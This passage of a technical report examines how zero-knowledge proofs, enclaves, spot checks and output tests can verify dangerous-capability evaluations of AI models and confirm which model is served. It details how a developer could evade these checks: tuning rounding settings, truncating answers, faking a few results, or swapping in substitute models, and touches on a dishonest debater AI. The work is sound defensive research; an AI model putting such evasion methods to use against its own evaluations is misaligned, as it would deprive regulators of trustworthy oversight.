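A valid proof is convincing only if its foundations are sound. One of these is the setup. Many systems, including ezkl, depend on public parameters that someone made from a secret random number α. The parameters are multiples of a fixed group element g, from αg and α²g upwards, and nobody can feasibly work back from them to α. To commit to a polynomial f, the prover uses them to compute c = f(α)g. To show that f(x) = y, it divides f(X) − y by X − x and publishes the quotient's value at α, again as a multiple of g. If y is false, the division leaves a remainder and the prover gets stuck. But someone who knows α can compute

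(f(α) − y) / (α − x)

as an ordinary number and so "prove" any value of y.

Whoever generates the parameters must therefore destroy α. South and colleagues used parameters from a public ceremony with many contributors, which are safe if at least one contributor deleted their part of the secret. Other systems avoid this problem by relying only on hash functions. One of them, Fractal, may also resist quantum computers, but when several provers use it jointly, the proof grows in proportion to the number of provers.

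The hash function matters in every system because a prover who could find two plans with the same root could open whichever gave the better score. Circuit designers often use special hash functions that need fewer constraints than SHA-256, but cryptographers have had less time to attack these functions.

In the Fiat–Shamir step, the prover is supposed to hash the public statement along with its commitments. Some real systems left the statement out, which allowed a dishonest prover to compute the challenge first and then look for a false statement that fitted it. The fix is to hash the circuit, c_W, c_P, the score and all the prover's messages.

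In 2025 researchers also found a more fundamental attack, which lets a dishonest prover prove a false result for a specially constructed computation. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier finds the attack exciting as theory but doesn't expect it to break real systems, because the situations it applies to are "highly contrived". That seems reasonable for a standard neural network, but the attack is still a good reason not to let the prover write the circuit alone.

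Mistakes in the circuit are a more ordinary danger. In the toy case, suppose the programmer forgot to make d₂ either 0 or 1. For item 3, the digits have to spell 11, and the honest values are d₀ = 1, d₁ = 1, d₂ = 0 and d₃ = 1. A cheat could set d₂ = 2 and d₃ = 0 instead, since

1 + 2 + (4 × 2) + 0 = 11.

The top digit is now 0, so the prediction matches the label and the score rises from 2 to 3. The proof would pass every check. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* that missing constraints of this kind have let attackers forge transactions in deployed systems.

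Circuits for neural networks contain many more constraints than they need, and Xue and colleagues built a tool that safely removes redundant ones. In circuits from ezkl and another toolkit, zkml, it removed a quarter of the constraints on average and almost half in the best case. It is easy to remove too many. Suppose a circuit requires that x + y = 10 and that x and y both lie between 0 and 10. Either range check can be removed, because it follows from the other one and the sum, but if both are removed, x = 50 and y = −40 would pass. The tool avoids this by recording which constraints justify each removal and refusing circular justifications.

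The software that builds circuits can also drop constraints by mistake. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested four toolchains by feeding them false intermediate values and checking whether they accepted them. It found 13 bugs, seven of which could let a false proof pass. One bug left out constraints that came after a return statement in the program. The developers fixed six of the seven. These were general-purpose toolchains, so the count can't be applied to ezkl, but the bugs show that correctly written circuit code can still produce an unsound circuit.

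Someone also has to compare the circuit with the plan. For the 300-item evaluation, an independent programmer could compile the agreed source code, check that the resulting verification key matches the one in the certificate, and try to get the circuit to accept deliberately wrong answers.

### A rounded copy of the model

Even a perfect proof applies to a rounded version of the model. Xue and colleagues explain that the toolkits multiply each number by a power of two and round down to a whole number. Suppose a classifier has weights 0.73 and −0.70, and an item has both features equal to 1. The original model's weighted sum is 0.03, so it predicts 1. With a multiplier of 16, the weights become 11 (from 11.68) and −12 (from −11.2), so the sum is −1 and the prediction changes to 0. A larger multiplier makes such changes rarer but needs more resources.

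South and colleagues report that rounding can change outputs by a few percent, and that they favoured lower resource use over accuracy for their larger models. They recommend checking the rounded model's results on the test set before starting the resource-intensive proof, and adjusting the settings if necessary. That is sensible when a developer wants to show good performance on a public benchmark. In a danger test, however, the developer could try different settings until the score fell below 120, and the final proof would not reveal the earlier attempts. The plan should therefore specify the rounding settings before the developer sees any test items. Practice items can show how much the rounding matters, as with the quantized copy in an enclave.

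Random choices need similar care. South and colleagues found them awkward to prove in an image generator, so they proved only the part after the random step. In the 300-item evaluation, the circuit could derive each random choice from the beacon value, or the plan could require the model to always pick its most likely token.

### When the grade comes from outside the circuit

The scorer G in the formal statement is a program, but some answers need an expert's judgement or a laboratory test. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2 October 2026) ask whether a zero-knowledge proof can cover such cases. They model the expert or laboratory as an oracle, which the prover and the verifier can both question without seeing how it works. In the sealed plan, the oracle would be the expert who grades an answer.

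There is a proof that no method works for every computation that uses an oracle, even if the verifier may spend much more time than the computation took. The result also holds for witness hiding, a weaker form of privacy in which the verifier may learn something about the secret but can't recover all of it or find another secret that would pass.

The proof uses an imaginary table of random zeros and ones, with m columns and one row for each of the 2ᵐ possible secrets. The prover claims to know a row that contains only zeros. When m is large, about 37% of such tables have no such row, so the claim is often false. A cheat can pick any row, pretend that it contains only zeros and otherwise behave exactly like an honest prover. The verifier can catch the cheat only by looking up that row in the real table, but can't do so without knowing the secret, which identifies the row.

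The result extends to debate, in which one AI system argues for a claim and another argues against it before a judge. If only the honest side knows the secret, the opponent and the judge together are in the same position as the verifier with the table. If both sides know the secret, a dishonest one can tell it to the judge.

The theorem shows only that one artificial computation has no private proof, and it assumes that the oracle's answers are random. It doesn't rule out a private proof for a particular expert-graded test or affect tests with an ordinary scoring program.

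Chiesa and colleagues also show that the problem can be avoided if the oracle signs each question together with its answer. The prover can then keep the signed answers secret while proving that they are validly signed and lead to the claimed result. The verifier never has to ask the oracle anything. This works for every computation of this type, assuming, as hash commitments do, that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. But everyone has to trust the signer to give genuine answers and protect its key, and the signer sees all the questions.

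For the 300-item evaluation, each expert would sign the model's answer together with a grade, and the circuit would check 300 signatures and add up the grades. The regulator would learn the score without seeing any answers. The paper's oracle always gives the same reply to the same question, but an expert who sees an answer twice may grade it differently. A prover could therefore collect several signed grades for one answer and use whichever it preferred. To prevent this, the expert should also sign the plan's root, the item number and the run number, and refuse to grade the same item twice in one run.

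## What zero-knowledge proofs of model runs cost

A proof takes time to make, space to store and time to check. The developer usually makes the proof and the regulator checks it. For Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a system called zkLLM, which took 388 seconds to make a 183 kB proof and 2.36 seconds to check it.

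A faster prover can produce a much larger proof. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) took 92.5 seconds to prove a run of a model more than four times as large, but the proof is 134.8 MiB and takes 18.8 seconds to check on one processor core. That is acceptable for an auditor who checks one evaluation, but not for an app that checks every reply. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, because they reveal some values from inside the run.

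### Where the cost arises

Matrix products make up most of a language model's arithmetic, but proving them correct takes fairly little computation. Suppose a prover claims that A × B = C, where each matrix is 1,000 by 1,000. The verifier can pick a random list r of 1,000 numbers and check whether A × (B × r) equals C × r. A wrong C almost never passes this check, which takes three million multiplications, while computing C in the ordinary way takes a billion. The sumcheck protocol, which both zkLLM and Sable use, applies a similar idea to matrices that the verifier can't see.

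Non-linear functions have no such shortcut. Softmax, for example, turns a model's attention scores into weights that add up to 1, which requires exponentials and a division. The prover usually handles such functions by showing that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proofs about training, softmax took 56–64% of proving time for models with one to two billion parameters at 512 tokens. The linear projections, feed-forward maps and output layer together took only 4 to 6 seconds.

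Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the number of softmax entries grows with the square of the text's length. Solberg's prover took 253 seconds for 16,384 tokens in four sequences and 398 seconds for the same number in one sequence.

The prover also has to commit to the values the model computes along the way. For 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32.5 billion parameters, Sable's prover commits to about 117 billion numbers, of which 34 billion are weights.

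The developer can commit to a model's weights once and reuse the commitment. By Solberg's figures, zkLLM took 986 seconds to commit to 13 billion parameters, or 76 seconds per billion. FlashProve, a system that Anthropic released in November 2026, took 2,324 seconds for 400.7 billion, or 5.8 seconds per billion, on a newer GPU. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), a FlashProve commitment covers roughly 16 million requests, after which the developer has to make a new one.

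Memory limits which model runs can be proved. The intermediate values for a 16,384-token sequence don't fit in the memory of Solberg's machine, so the program works through the model one layer at a time and recomputes some values instead of storing them. It still needs 72 GiB on the GPU and 175 GiB on the host. FlashProve needs an 80 GB GPU and about 290 GB of host memory. In tests for *NanoZK* (2026), the older toolkit ezkl ran out of memory, with 64 GB available, at model widths above 512, and even the smallest version of GPT-2 has a width of 768.

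### One proof per token, or one per answer

Making a separate proof for each pass of the model, which means one proof per token, is very slow. *ZKTorch* (2025), from Daniel Kang's research group, took about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B, according to *DiFR* (2025), a paper on ways to check model runs with less computation. At that rate, proving the 600,000 output tokens of the 300-item evaluation would take about 50 years.

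But once the answer exists, the prover doesn't have to go through it token by token. The model can process the prompt and the whole answer in one pass, which gives the token it would choose at each position. The proof must then show that these match the tokens in the answer. Solberg's proofs cover whole replies, and the computation they need depends on the total length of the prompt and reply, and very little on how much of that text the model wrote.

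*DiFR* repeats a far too high estimate that zkLLM would need about 23 days of committing and 18 days of proving for a reply of 2,000 tokens. The calculation multiplies both of zkLLM's times by 2,000, but the developer commits to the weights only once, and zkLLM's 803 seconds of proving already cover a sequence of 2,048 tokens. The total, including the commitment, is about 30 minutes, plus the time needed to prove that the model chose each token.

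### What researchers and vendors have measured

*ZKML* (Kang and three colleagues, 2024) compiles a model into a general-purpose circuit. *zkLLM*, from the same year, uses methods designed for language models and handled models with up to 13 billion parameters. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sped up the proofs for a much smaller model, GPT-2. *ZKTorch* covers 61 common types of layer and merges their proofs as it goes, which makes proving up to six times faster.

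The company Lagrange says its DeepProve-1 was the first system to prove a full language-model inference, using GPT-2 in 2025. Lagrange later moved on to Gemma3. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured the DeepProve software separately. The software took 104 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 and 526 seconds for the large version, both at a context length of 16 tokens. Raising the length from 4 to 32 tokens multiplied the time by only 1.8, so much of the time at these lengths must be fixed.

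The table lists one result for each main system and two for Sable. A proof of a forward pass shows that the model computed its output scores correctly. A proof of generated text must also show that the reply follows from those scores.

| System and date | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Proving time | What the proof covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama-2-13B | 2,048 | One A100 GPU | 803 s | A forward pass | Peer-reviewed |
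| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | – | 16-core CPU | 21.8 s | A forward pass | Peer-reviewed |
| ZKTorch, July 2025 | Llama-2-7B | 1 | – | 2,646 s | A forward pass | Preprint |
| DeepProve, measured September 2026 | GPT-2 Small | 16 | 32 CPU threads | 104 s | Model inference | Preprint |
| Attestable, August 2026 | Not Llama 4 Maverick | Up to about 16,000 | One H100 GPU | 53–77 tokens per second | Model inference | Vendor's claim, no public code |
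| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 24 × 1,024 | One H100 GPU | 223 s | One generated token per window, or every reply token under a looser rule | Developer's report, public code |
| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s | A whole reply, without zero knowledge | Preprint, public code |
| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 398 s | A whole reply, without zero knowledge | Preprint, public code |

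The fastest figures have received the least outside scrutiny. zkLLM and zkGPT appeared at peer-reviewed security conferences. The figures for FlashProve and Sable come from their developers, but anyone with the right GPU can run the published code. Attestable's figures are harder to judge. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company labels them alpha results and says the limited text length and integer arithmetic are temporary restrictions.

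Solberg compares systems by dividing proving time by the number of parameters and tokens. On that measure, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM. Part of the gain comes from a GPU with 3.5 times as many cores, and zkLLM also does extra work to hide the weights. But FlashProve hides the weights too and matches Sable's speed if one counts only the parameters its model uses for each token (about 16 billion of the 400 billion), so the improvement over two years is real. On the same Llama 4 model, an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens, according to Anthropic in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

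FlashProve's main benchmark checks one generated token in each window of 1,024. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that checking every reply token made no measurable difference to the speed. Even with every token checked, FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as a valid shorter one. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a developer could cut answers off just before the result so that they count as wrong. Sable's proof, by contrast, includes the rule for when the model stops writing.

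### The bill for 300 items

FlashProve has the best published rate, about 110 tokens a second on one GPU. For the 300-item evaluation, that gives

600,000 / 110 ≈ 5,450 seconds,

or about an hour and a half. But FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, and the answers in the example have about 2,000. So this figure gives an idea of the scale but doesn't describe a test that anyone could run today.

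Sable can handle the full answers. Suppose each item's prompt and answer together fill 4,096 tokens, and the developer proves four items at a time. Seventy-five such proofs would take

75 × 253 ≈ 19,000 seconds,

or 5.3 hours on one GPU. At Solberg's rental price of $2.50 an hour, that costs about $13. The proofs would fill 17.5 GiB, and checking them on one core would take about 34 minutes. Sable can also prove random sampling from a seed fixed in advance, so the plan could use the beacon value.

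Both systems let the checker see the prompt and the reply, so these proofs would suit an auditor who is allowed to see the test items but not a regulator who isn't. To hide the prompt and reply, the developer would have to wrap the proofs in another proof that the first ones are valid and lead to the reported score. Solberg estimates that the first such layer would take about 10% as much work as the main proof, but only parts of it exist. Without zero knowledge, about 19,000 Sable proofs would also reveal the weights. Seventy-five is far below that, but a developer with a closed model may still not want to release any proofs without zero knowledge.

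Rounding the model to integers for the proof also changes its answers. The most likely token in Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B differs from the 16-bit model's at 13.7% of positions in a standard text. For FlashProve, the figure is 6.8% or 9.4%, depending on the text. Over 2,000 tokens, the two versions will almost certainly diverge. Anthropic's researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software with the integer model's choices, and none matched at every position.

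The developer therefore has to run the evaluation on the integer version. Solberg's version scored 81.8% on MMLU, compared with 83.2% for the 16-bit model. A drop of 1.4 points is about four items out of 300, so the danger threshold needs the same kind of adjustment as for a quantized copy in an enclave.

### How far this extrapolates to a frontier model

Developers rarely publish the size of their frontier models. If a model used 100 billion parameters for each token, the proofs would take a little over nine hours on one GPU at FlashProve's rate per parameter. The items are independent, so ten GPUs could finish in about an hour.

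That extrapolation is reasonable for short answers from a larger model of similar design. It assumes that proving time grows in proportion to the parameters used and that the prover can stream several terabytes of weights through one GPU. Nobody has shown either at that size. The largest model in the table has 400 billion parameters, which take up about 200 GB in a 4-bit version.

The extrapolation fails for agents. An agent task can produce a million tokens, while the longest sequence Solberg proved has 16,384. A trial with 32,000 tokens ran out of GPU memory even though it used only four of the model's 64 layers. At a million tokens, attention would need about 3,700 times as many softmax entries as at 16,384. The price of a proof for a question-and-answer test is now modest, but these methods cannot yet prove runs of the dangerous-capability tests that use agents.

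### Running first and proving later

A developer can prove the answers after the model has written them. It can run all 300 items at normal speed, publish a commitment to the answers, and generate the proofs overnight. The evaluator gets the score at once, but the regulator should treat it as provisional until the proofs arrive.

For this to work, the software that answers the questions must do exactly the arithmetic that the proof later covers. Solberg wrote a program that runs the integer model directly. For a single user, it produces 27.5 tokens a second, slightly more than an ordinary 8-bit version on the same GPU. With 32 users at once, it runs at 79% of the 8-bit version's rate. Running the provable version therefore adds little time. Almost all the extra time is spent on the proof, which takes 41 to 50 times as long as the run.

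*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, proposes a way to avoid a separate integer model. The ordinary software runs unchanged and records selected values. Afterwards, the prover commits to the record and proves that each sampled step is correct within a stated rounding error. So far, full proofs of this kind exist only for small models. One such proof, for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds on a GPU.

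The developer can also wait until somebody asks for a proof. ZKMLOps, a framework for building proofs into routine AI operations, considers these on-demand audits the best use of full zero-knowledge proofs. If a developer runs 20 sealed evaluations a year and the regulator asks for proof of one, the proving bill falls by 95% compared with proving all 20. The developer has to keep the weights, transcripts and seeds, and commit to every run beforehand so that it can't prepare a clean version after the request. The agreement should set a deadline and treat a missing proof as a failed one, because otherwise a developer that had cheated could refuse to provide it.

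### Spot checks

A regulator can also ask for proofs of some items only. Suppose 30 of the 300 results are false. The developer commits to all 300, and a beacon value released afterwards selects 30 items to prove. The fraud escapes if all 30 come from the 270 honest results, which has a probability of

(270/300) × (269/299) × … × (241/271) ≈ 3.6%.

The developer does a tenth of the proving, and a cheat of this size has a 96% chance of being caught.

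But a developer may need only eight false results, not 30. If the danger mark is 120, recording eight correct answers as failures would lower a score of 120 to 112. A check of 30 random items has about a 43% chance of missing all eight. Drawing only from the 188 recorded failures, as in an audit, cuts that chance to about 24%, or to 4.3% with 60 proofs. At Sable's speed, 60 proofs take a little over an hour and cost less than $3.

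Proving all 300 items would cost only about $13, so a spot check makes little sense for a test this small. It becomes worthwhile when each item is expensive to prove, as it would be with a much larger model.

The developer must not control which results are sampled. If it chose the sample by hashing its own commitment, it could change a salt and hash again until the sample missed every false result. If each sample had a 3.6% chance of missing them all, this would take about 28 attempts on average and hardly any time.

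Song's design applies spot checks inside a single run. It divides the computation into blocks and proves a random selection. If at least half of the computation is false, each block drawn has at least an even chance of exposing it, and the chance of escape after k draws is at most (1/2)ᵏ. The standard version lets the prover derive the draw from its own commitments, so Song assumes that a cheat might retry 2⁶⁴ times and takes 105 samples from each of three groups. The chance that any attempt succeeds for one group is then at most

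2⁶⁴ × (1/2)¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹.

A version that uses an outside source of randomness needs 153 samples in total instead of 315, partly because it allows a higher chance of error.

This check is not guaranteed to catch fraud below the threshold. At the default threshold of one half, a provider could skip just under half of the work on every reply and still pass. Song argues that the usual ways of saving money, such as swapping in a cheaper model, affect much more than half of the work. But a developer who wants a low score on a danger test may need to alter only a few steps. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6, and even that threshold may be too high to catch such a developer.

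An even faster method uses no proof system. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the prover commits to all the values in a run and opens only those along a random path through the network. For Llama-2-7B, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.44 milliseconds, compared with minutes of proving for zkLLM. But the prover also has to open the weights along the path, so each check reveals a little of the model. Each path also covers only a tiny part of the computation. An auditor could use this method for frequent checks on an open-weight model, since small leaks don't matter there and repeated checks would eventually catch a prover who keeps cheating.

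### Whether frontier scale is out of reach

Many researchers regard full proofs as impractical for large models. *DiFR* calls their overhead prohibitive, and *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, February 2026) describes them as infeasible for large models. The results of November 2026 have made that view largely outdated for short texts, but it still holds for a company that wants to prove every reply to every customer. Anthropic measured an overhead of about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary software, and 94 times under the heaviest load.

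A 50-fold increase in cost is tolerable when the original run costs less than a dollar, but nobody will pay it for a training run that costs tens of millions. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that the obstacle is the usual method of proving, not the size of the models. Their June 2026 proposal covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

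Under the proposal, the developer would commit to a training specification before the run starts. During the run, the system would observe the traffic between machines and commit to intermediate results as they appear. A zero-knowledge virtual machine, a proof system for ordinary programs, would then check the recorded steps. It would have built-in support for the floating-point formats that GPUs use, so the proof would cover the actual computation rather than an integer version of it. The system would produce one proof for the starting state, others for steps throughout the run, and attestations that the run stayed within agreed rules. The specification would stay private, which would protect the model's architecture.

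Peigné and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips, and would add a single-digit-percent overhead on the training side. Both the date and the overhead are projections, and the paper's abstract reports no measured training run or proving time. They also list 13 open research and engineering problems.

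The phrase "on the training side" covers committing to intermediate results but not making the proofs, which other machines could do later. The commitments could plausibly slow a training cluster by only a few percent, since they take little more than hashing. The abstract doesn't estimate how much computing the proofs would take. With an overhead like Sable's, proving every step would take more than 40 times the computing of the training run. The developer would have to prove a small random sample of steps, or somebody would have to find a far more efficient way to prove floating-point arithmetic.

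## Checking that the tested model is the model in use

A certificate ties the score of 112 out of 300 to a model hash, but customers buy access to a model under a product name and see only its answers. The developer may be using that name for a later checkpoint (a version saved after more training), a compressed copy, or the certified weights with a different system prompt, tools or safety filter.

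According to *AgentProv* (2026), earlier researchers flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models because their answers followed a different distribution from the reference model's. Such differences can come from a bug as well as from a cheaper substitute model. *DiFR* describes a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, so that some English prompts got answers with Thai or Chinese characters. The bug was in the serving software, so a hash of the weights alone would not have revealed it.

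### What the hash should cover

Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, point out that a commitment binds particular weights and not a marketing name. Someone has to keep a registry that links the two. They would also have the registry fix the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), the rules for choosing tokens and the software version. A certificate for a dangerous-capability test needs a few more entries:

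| Part of the product | What to hash or record | Change that should void a low danger score |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every weight file, including add-on weights from fine-tuning, and the number format | Any further training; compression, unless the plan allowed for it |
| Serving software | Inference code, tokenizer and version numbers | A change that alters answers by more than the plan's tolerance |
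| System prompt | The full text | A new prompt, if the test used the old one |
| Tools | The list, with versions and permissions | A new tool or wider permissions |
| Safety filter | The filter's own weights, rules and settings | Removal or loosening, if the filter was on during the test |
| Limits | Answer length, attempts and sampling settings | Longer answers or more attempts |

The certificate can stay in force after changes that can only reduce what the product does, such as a stricter filter. If the evaluator tested the bare weights with every permitted tool and no filter, later changes to the filter matter much less, because the test already assumed that an attacker would get past it. Developers change system prompts and filters far more often than weights, which is a good reason to test this way.

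Each part can have its own salted hash in a Merkle tree, as in the sealed plan. The developer could then prove that the system prompt is unchanged without publishing it.

### A signed answer from an enclave

The enclave protocol by Schnabl and colleagues has a final step for users:

1. A new enclave downloads the signed audit statements from the transparency log and includes them in its own attestation.
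2. The developer sends the encrypted weights. The enclave hashes them and stops if the hash doesn't match the log.
3. The user checks the attestation and sends a prompt that only this enclave can decrypt.
4. The enclave runs the model and signs a statement that links the model hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.
5. The user checks the statement against the log.

A user who gets a dangerous answer can show the signed statement to a regulator, and the developer can't claim that another model wrote it. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest that after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could use such statements to prove in court that the model driving the car had passed its audit.

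If the audit covered only a compressed copy of the model, a user could receive an answer from the full model alongside the copy's score, so the user's software should display the hashes of both models. The signature also does not cover a filter or system prompt that runs outside the enclave.

At the prototype's speed and price, a 500-token answer would take four and a half minutes and cost about 3 cents. A GPU enclave would be far faster and would probably add about a fifth or less to the ordinary cost. Each session starts in a fresh enclave to keep one user's prompts from reaching the next user. Loading the prototype's small model took up to two minutes, so a provider would have to start enclaves in advance.

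### Challenging the developer to prove an answer

South and colleagues propose a check that requires no extra work until someone requests it. A user or auditor picks an earlier answer from the service, and the developer must then produce a zero-knowledge proof that weights with the certified hash produce that answer from the original prompt. A developer that can't do so fails the challenge. Users can challenge answers that look suspicious, or pick them at random to get a statistical guarantee about the rest.

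The developer should sign a receipt for every answer. Otherwise the developer could deny having given an answer, or a user could invent an answer that the model never wrote. The receipt also has to fix the random seed. If the developer could choose the seed freely, it could search for a seed that makes the certified model produce the same answer as a substitute model, which is feasible when the answer is short.

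South and colleagues accept a match "within accuracy bounds", because the proof uses a rounded model. That works for a classifier whose output is a number, but Anthropic's researchers found with FlashProve that a rounded language model soon writes different text from the original. An honest developer would fail most challenges unless it also served the rounded model to customers.

A successful proof shows only that the certified weights can produce the answer. The developer could have served a substitute model and run the certified one only after the challenge. This does no harm for that answer, since the certified model would have given the same one. But a few successful challenges on easy questions, where both models agree, are weak evidence that the service runs the certified model.

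Proving only part of each run takes less computation, but it weakens the challenge. Lim and Yong, like Song, prove a few randomly chosen chunks of a run. For one run of Llama-2-70B, they proved 5 of 163 chunks in 21 minutes. Three of the five were picked at random from 161, so a single false chunk among those 161 had a 3/161 chance of discovery, or 1.9%. It would take 160 independent audits to have a 95% chance of catching the same fault. A developer might need only one false chunk near the end to make the certified model's run produce the answer already given. Lim and Yong, who have a commercial interest in the method, don't claim that every substitution can be disguised so easily, though.

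### Recomputing answers on hardware that rounds differently

A trusted party with a copy of the weights can run the prompt again, but even an honest second run can give a different answer, because rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, since each 4 is lost to rounding, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs) add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the server handles together). *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example in which the same operation yields 0 on one Nvidia GPU and 0.0020 on another.

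Such differences soon change the text a model generates. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the model always chose its most likely token. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites a study of 12 hardware and software setups in which reasoning models' outputs diverged within about 100 tokens on essentially every problem.

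Mixture-of-experts models add another source of variation. They send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. If experts have limited capacity, other customers' requests in the same batch can affect which experts process a token.

*DiFR* checks each token separately instead of comparing whole answers. The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's answer through the model in one pass, so an early difference doesn't affect the checks on later tokens. The provider's software picks each token by adding random numbers, fixed by the seed, to the model's scores and taking the highest total. The verifier repeats this with the same seed. Suppose the provider chose "red", but the verifier's totals are 7.31 for "blue" and 7.30 for "red". Rounding explains a gap of 0.01 but would hardly explain a gap of 4. In the experiments, the verifier picked the same token more than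 98% of the time, and the average gap over many tokens exposed a changed model.

A second version compares fingerprints, short summaries of the model's internal values that the provider saves during the run. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model and the hardest case tested. The accuracy measure covers only false-alarm rates up to 1%, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

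| What the provider changed | Accuracy from tokens and seed | Accuracy from fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.98 with 300 tokens, 1.00 with 1,000 | 0.99 with 2 tokens, 1.00 with 4 |
| Working memory compressed to 8 bits | 0.93 with 3,000, 1.00 with 10,000 | 0.93 with 8, 1.00 with 16 |
| Temperature raised from 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.50 with 10,000 | 0.51 with 16 |
| Wrong random seed | 1.00 with 100 | 0.51 with 16 |

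The token check missed the small temperature change because the researchers had pooled honest runs from different GPUs, which widened the range they had to accept as normal. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. Fingerprints can't detect a wrong seed or temperature, because a provider could write any text, run the certified model over it and save valid fingerprints.

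Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that verifiers don't need to tolerate any mismatch. The apparent randomness mostly disappears if the provider records five things: the GPU model, the exact weights, how the work was split across GPUs, the software versions and the batch size at each step. With these fixed, repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results, including on several mixture-of-experts models. The exception was certain software for compressed weights, in which parallel additions finish in an unpredictable order.

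Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia GPU on an ordinary processor, so a verifier using it wouldn't need the provider's hardware. So far it covers a small model that doesn't use a mixture-of-experts design.

Providers can also make their own output repeatable. Software that always adds numbers in the same order removes the effect of batch size. This reportedly slows matrix multiplication by about 20%, though DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for its own version. *LLM-42* (2026) describes an approach with less overhead, in which the server generates text at full speed, rechecks it in a fixed order and rolls back where the results differ. *EigenAI* (2026), a company's description of its own service, describes using exact repeatability to settle disputes, since two runs by honest operators must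 then be identical.

All these checks require the model's weights. Anyone can recompute an open-weight model's answers, but users of a closed model have to trust the developer, or an auditor or public institute that has a copy of the weights.

### Judging from the text alone

Some tests need no seed, logs or help from the provider, though the tester still needs the claimed model's weights. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, scores how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the scores together, so the test first corrects for that shift. It then counts the answers that remain very surprising and flags the provider if there are more than an honest one would produce.

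In simulated audits of 200 requests, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services, and the requests cost less than $0.16 in total. The chance of detection depended heavily on the substitute. These results are for Qwen3.8-27B with ordinary user settings:

| Substitute | 5% of answers replaced | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 94% | 100% | 100% |
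| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| The same release, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last row is the most worrying for a certificate, because a developer who swaps models would most likely use another version of its own model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test of resellers that also estimates the share of answers that came from a substitute.

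Text tests are less suited to handling changes outside the weights, such as a different system prompt or temperature. *API-TAIL* treats a default system prompt as a legitimate difference, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that its test is barely sensitive to changes in temperature. Other tests wrongly flag an honest provider because its system prompt differs. *AgentProv* tries to avoid such false alarms by looking at which tools a model calls, and it told the two models apart in all 630 pairs tested.

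### Catching a provider who swaps one answer in twenty

Suppose the certified model scored 112, and the developer now answers 5% of requests with a copy compressed to 4 bits. An auditor who holds the certified weights buys 60 answers of 1,000 tokens each through ordinary accounts. Every customer's receipt includes the seed, so the developer can't recognise the auditor by a request for one. The chance that at least one of the 60 came from the copy is

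1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

By *DiFR*'s figures, 1,000 tokens are enough to identify nearly every compressed answer at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But that rate applies to each answer. Over 60 answers, the chance of at least one false alarm from an honest developer is

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%.

After each alarm, the auditor could require an exact re-run of that answer from the developer's logs. An honest developer would have to explain fewer than one answer on average, and the chance of catching the cheat would stay near 95%. This is better than waiting for three alarms before accusing anyone, which would leave an honest developer with only about a 2% chance of being accused but lower the chance of catching the cheat to 70%. The re-run plan assumes that exact re-runs, which Cankaya tested on rented GPUs, also work on the developer's own servers.

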